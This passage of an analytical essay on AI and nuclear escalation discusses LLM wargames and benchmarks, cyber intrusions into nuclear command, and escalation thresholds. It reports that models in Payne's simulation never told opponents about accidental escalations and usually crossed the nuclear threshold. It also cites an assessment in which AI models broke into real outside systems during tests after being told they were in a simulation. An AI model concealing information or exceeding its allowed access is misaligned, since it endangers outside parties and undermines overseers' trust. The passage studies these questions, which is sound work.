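Payne also built accidents into the games. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with an action up to three rungs higher. Only the model that had the accident was informed of it. Accidents occurred in 18 games, and no model told its opponent, even though the prompts raised the possibility. Without that explanation, opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression, whereas Kahn had presumed that the other side would accept an unauthorised explosion as an accident.

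The accident rule produced both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and multiple tactical strikes (725) in the other. Some footnotes in the paper wrongly describe these outcomes as choices. Only Gemini chose all-out war, on turn 4 of a game whose prompt warned of an imminent enemy attack.

Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios, because he built the deadlines into particular scenarios. Two of those scenarios practically invite nuclear use, and in one of them the player is told that success requires "decisive nuclear action". The contest over minerals is better evidence, because its prompt does not mention nuclear weapons and GPT-5.2 still reached at least 450 in both its games. Payne also reports that GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate in earlier runs of the first-strike scenario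 without an enforced deadline, but he gives no figures.

The rules also reward escalation. The side that takes the more forceful action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and nobody can retaliate after the final turn. A real government that used a nuclear weapon to win mining rights would still face retaliation afterwards. The last-minute strikes and the lack of concessions are therefore weaker evidence about real crises.

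The turn limit took away the models' later chances to act, but it did not shorten their reasoning on any turn. The games are therefore relevant to Horowitz's fear of losing before one can act, but hardly at all to the hurried judgement that Petrov avoided. Models released since then may behave differently.

### The same question asked five times

A much larger test, published in August 2026, found far less nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI assembled 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country each model advised and gave every prompt to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 responses. For the escalation scenarios, they reduced Kahn's 44 rungs to five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force.

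Each model chose a nuclear option in between 8% and 23% of its responses to the escalation scenarios. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so differences between models cannot fully explain why these results differ from Payne's.

Part of the contrast arises because the figure for Payne's simulation counts whole games, while the benchmark counts single answers. If each player in the simulation had used nuclear weapons on a random 2% of its turns, an average game of about 16 turns, or 32 choices across both players, would have had a 48% chance of at least one use (1 − 0.98^32). That is still far below 95%. The rest of the gap probably reflects Payne's rules and an opponent who also escalates, whereas the benchmark asks a single question and nothing happens afterwards.

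The benchmark has no deadlines, so it cannot confirm Payne's comparison. Its closest equivalent to a deadline is a pair of added sentences, which warn that the state's survival is at stake and raise a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. They increased the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. The choice of country mattered more. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some differences between countries may reflect real nuclear doctrines.

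They have no answers from human experts for comparison. The five options also don't include sending the enemy a private message or asking for more information, which are among the steps leaders unsure of a warning would most want to take.

The answers were often inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Advisers with enough time could discover this by repeating a question, but those with time to ask only once would have no sign that the next answer might be different.

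## Do rivals see the same thresholds in cyber operations and autonomous weapons?

Extra time helps leaders only if they can work out what the other side has done. James Johnson, a political scientist at the University of Aberdeen, argues that AI will make this harder. His book *AI and the Bomb* (2023) opens with an imagined flash war between China and the United States. According to *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of the book in Arms Control Today, the war lasts less than two hours and kills millions, and afterwards nobody on either side can explain exactly what happened.

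### New rungs and shortcuts

In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, Johnson (2021) calls the escalation ladder a useful though limited metaphor for thinking about leaders' options. He argues that AI is adding rungs and shortcuts, which makes it easier for one state to misjudge which rung another is on. Almost anyone would see a nuclear reply to a small conventional attack as escalation, but it is less clear whether spying on a computer network that commands both nuclear and conventional forces counts. Kahn's 1965 ladder has no obvious place for such spying.

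Johnson worries about inadvertent escalation, in which a state crosses a threshold through an act it considers minor. He takes three causes from the political scientist Barry Posen: the security dilemma, the fog of war and offensive military doctrine.

In a security dilemma, a state that arms to protect itself makes its rival feel less safe, and the rival responds. Johnson sees this danger in the use of AI to track launchers and submarines, which Horowitz discussed, because a rival may fear for its nuclear forces even if nobody plans to attack them. Armed forces that depend on digital networks can also be attacked through them, which gives both sides a reason to strike first. According to Arms Control Today, Johnson also describes states coming to fear private firms, whose satellites and data have military uses and which governments don't fully control.

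Johnson thinks better sensors may not reduce the fog of war, the confusion that surrounds any fighting. Leaders may receive more information than they can check, some of it forged, and fall back on what they already believe. In 2019, after a terrorist attack in Jammu and Kashmir, false stories and doctored images spread on social media during an Indian election campaign and added to calls for retaliation against Pakistan. None of this required AI, which would mainly make such forgeries easier to produce and more convincing. Johnson also concedes that AI could reduce the confusion. Better early warning, for example, might help China tell whether incoming American weapons were nuclear or conventional.

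Under an offensive doctrine, a conventional campaign may begin with attacks on the enemy's command centres and air defences. If those also control or protect nuclear weapons, the enemy may conclude that a disarming strike has begun. AI could make such a campaign faster and more precise. Chinese analysts worry that American AI weapons would overwhelm China's air defences and leave commanders less time to respond. Johnson finds that these analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, which may heighten their fear.

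He describes how these things could happen but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Much of his argument would apply to any fast and ambiguous technology. States have been hacking each other for decades, though, so cyber operations offer a way to test whether rivals misread each other's steps.

### One intrusion seen from both sides

Suppose the United States and China are in a crisis over Taiwan, and American hackers are inside a Chinese network that carries orders to both conventional and nuclear missile units. This invented example follows the reasoning in Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020).

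Officials in Washington see the intrusion as a precaution. They want to know at once if China prepares to use nuclear weapons, and access to the network may let them watch continuously, which high-resolution satellites in low orbit can't do. Since the intrusion has hurt nobody and disabled nothing, they might well consider it one of the mildest steps available.

Then Chinese technicians find the intruders. They can't quickly tell whether the hostile code only copies data or could also shut the network down. Even if it only copies data, the intruders could use the same weakness to send in something worse until the technicians find and fix it. The stolen data might also reveal where China's mobile launchers are, which an attacker would need to know. The technicians know for certain that one of their defences has failed, whereas a state rarely learns whether its camouflage has fooled a satellite.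 Leaders in Beijing could reasonably fear that the Americans are preparing a first strike.

China might respond by dispersing its launchers or authorizing local commanders to fire if they lose contact with Beijing. Washington could then mistake these precautions for preparations to attack. Each government would believe it had acted defensively and that the other had approached the nuclear threshold.

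*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of US and Chinese cyber policy, explains that hackers must usually prepare a serious attack from inside the target's network, often for months, and that the victim can seldom distinguish this from espionage. Access gained for either purpose can also serve the other. Some evidence suggests that the hackers who blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015 began by spying. Defenders search harder during a crisis, so they may discover an old intrusion when misreading it would be especially dangerous. The study found that Chinese writings did not discuss the resulting risk of escalation, and that the two governments had no crisis channel specifically for cyberspace.

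Acton thinks Washington is more confident than Moscow that its nuclear forces would survive an attack. But if American officials believed that Russia was tampering with their early-warning system in the same way, they might think a Russian nuclear strike was coming. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review explicitly kept open a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems.

Experts within one country can disagree too. Three Russian specialists, one of them a former general in the missile forces, wrote that Russia's nuclear command systems were probably not vulnerable to cyber attack because they were isolated. At about the same time, another influential Russian scholar said cyber weapons were probably the most dangerous non-nuclear threat to nuclear forces. An American planner could not know which view would prevail in the Kremlin during a crisis.

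### When a third party is responsible

The victim may also blame the wrong intruder. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered someone had hacked into its military networks. Acton quotes Richard Clarke, a White House official, as saying the government "assumed" Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Investigators usually become more accurate with time, but leaders in a crisis may have to act before the investigation is finished.

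In catalytic escalation, a third party sets two nuclear states against each other. Cold War strategists occasionally imagined that China might fire a missile from a submarine and let the superpowers blame each other. Acton calls that fear absurd, but he thinks cyber operations make an accidental version plausible. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to enter American nuclear networks, so Washington could find code left by one and blame another.

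Johnson's scenarios, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, mostly involve deliberate acts. In one, someone floods social media with false satellite images of missile launchers on the move, and the apparent target strikes first. He also gives a real case from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry then exposed the report as fiction. The case shows that a fake report can lead a minister to make a nuclear threat, but that a denial can work when neither side is expecting an attack.

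An intrusion may not reflect any government's intention. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic examined four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests, after being told they were in a simulation. A state that discovered such an intrusion during a crisis might blame its rival, though this is an inference and not a finding of the assessment.

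### What the record of cyber conflict shows

If states often mistook espionage for attack, some cyber operations should already have led to violence. Lonergan and Lonergan (2023), in *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace*, looked for such cases in several databases of incidents between rival states and traced American dealings with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Their chapter *Patterns of Escalation in Cyberspace* (2023) reports little support for the claim that espionage campaigns cause escalation. The United States was more willing to use cyber operations against Iran and North Korea, but the Lonergans found nothing there they could reasonably call escalatory. A Cato Institute paper on cyber actions from 2000 to 2016 likewise found restraint and few aggressive attacks.

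These records are incomplete because governments keep many operations secret. An attack that looks unprovoked may be a reply to one that outsiders never heard about. But a war is much harder to hide, so the absence of armed retaliation is stronger evidence than any count of incidents.

Experiments suggest the same. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a survey in which 800 people chose responses to a crisis. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% preferred minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose more aggressive options.

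The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were much less willing to escalate after a cyber attack than after a conventional or nuclear attack that did the same damage. Schneider (2018) presented a survey experiment of this kind with nine versions of an attack on an American power plant, each pairing a type of weapon (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with an effect (economic harm, deaths or nuclear fallout). Researchers could therefore compare support for retaliatory air strikes when only the type of weapon changed.

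Kreps and Schneider concluded from a survey of Americans that there is a firebreak between cyber attacks and physical force. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) accepts that cyber operations have so far relieved pressure, partly because they are covert and rarely kill anyone. But it argues that the firebreak may also encourage a first attack, because an enemy would expect a restrained reply if Americans wouldn't take a surprise cyber attack very seriously. The temptation would be strongest when war already seemed likely, because a cyber weapon may stop working once the other side repairs the weakness it exploits. Since the survey asked only Americans, it can't show whether their rivals recognise the same boundary.

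The larger gap in the evidence is that nobody has experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers, as the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out. The evidence of restraint comes mostly from calmer times.

People also ran most of the operations in that record, and some of the reasons for restraint depend on people working slowly. For instance, a cyber weapon might not be ready when a crisis begins, and its effects are uncertain. AI that prepared attacks in hours would weaken the first constraint and perhaps the second. It would not change the reluctance to kill, which is probably the more important reason that governments have responded to hacking with hacking. The record is therefore more useful for judging how leaders value a cyber attack than for predicting how many attacks they will face at once.

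Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, describe escalation in terms of gain and lag. Gain is the size of a response relative to what provoked it, like the multipliers of 1.1 and 0.9 in the earlier illustration of a flash war. They judge that gain has been high within cyberspace, where conflict has intensified for decades, but low between cyberspace and physical war. Lag is the delay before a response, and they think a longer lag is more dangerous. If a state takes months to retaliate, its target may mistake the retaliation for an unprovoked attack. Machine speed could therefore make cause and effect easier to see, though leaders would have less time to act on what they saw.

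### A wargame about hacking nuclear command

The most direct evidence on the command-network problem comes from *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), which reports on a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power in a territorial dispute with an equally powerful rival. Some teams had an "exploit" that could stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons, some learned that the enemy had one against them, and others were in both situations or neither. In the first scenario the enemy seized a disputed region, and in the second it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

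| Team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert, scenario 1 | Used its exploit, scenario 2 | Used nuclear weapons, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

Many players on the vulnerable teams said that the vulnerability made them more cautious, because they doubted that their own weapons would work. Fear of losing those weapons did not drive the teams to fire first, which counts against the most alarming reading of the Taiwan example. The teams with an exploit were the aggressive ones, and many combined it with plans for conventional strikes on the enemy's nuclear forces.

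The game also supports Johnson's point about thresholds. Many players said they used the exploit because it was a "less escalatory option". Yet one team with a vulnerability gave lower commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons if the enemy successfully attacked its command system. If those players had faced each other, one side could have taken what it considered a mild step and set off a nuclear response.

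The teams never faced each other, because the game had no live opponent. They learned of their vulnerability from an intelligence report rather than by interpreting suspicious code, so the game did not test the confusion between espionage and attack. Schneider and her colleagues deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. At most about ten teams used nuclear weapons, so the difference between 21% and 11% is uncertain. Still, the human players respected the nuclear threshold far more than Payne's language models, which identified it but usually crossed it.

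### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Uncrewed weapons may have added a lower rung to the escalation ladder. In June 2019 Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone. President Donald Trump cancelled retaliatory air strikes at the last minute because he was concerned they might kill about 150 people, and allowed a cyber attack on Iranian computer systems instead. *The Escalation Inversion* cites the case to show that cyber operations can relieve pressure, since Trump correctly expected that Iran would not respond with violence. Both governments hit back without killing anyone, but the air strikes came close enough to happening to show that losing a drone was not trivial.

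In *Wargame of Drones*, Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) had national security professionals play similar crises in which the enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. The players showed more restraint after losing the drone. This fits the RAND game, in which the nature of the fighting changed once people died.

A government may also send a drone where it would not risk a pilot, and its rival may be more willing to shoot down a drone. Each incident would be less dangerous, but there could be many more of them. The evidence also concerns cases where machines are the target. If an autonomous boat kills a sailor instead, its owner may call it a malfunction, but the sailor's government can't inspect the boat's settings and may see the death as an attack.

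### Making a threshold visible

Kahn's nuclear firebreak works partly because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. Rivals would have to create a similarly clear threshold for cyber operations. Acton suggests that they agree not to launch cyber operations against each other's nuclear forces and command systems. Inspectors could not verify such a promise, but a state that broke it would risk discovery and retaliation in kind.

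He finds some encouragement in a 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. In 2018 an American counter-intelligence agency judged that Chinese activity was lower than it had been. But spying on nuclear command is more valuable in a crisis than stealing trade secrets. Schneider's players found the exploit so attractive that just over 30% of the teams without it included it in their plans for the second scenario anyway.

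Governments would also have to decide which networks the promise covered. Many systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and an army at war will want to attack the conventional part. Separating the two would make the boundary easier to respect, but it would be expensive and would show an enemy which networks mattered most. Acton proposes, as a first step, that only a head of state or government should be able to approve an operation against these systems. That would at least ensure that someone responsible for the wider crisis had considered how the other side might interpret the operation.
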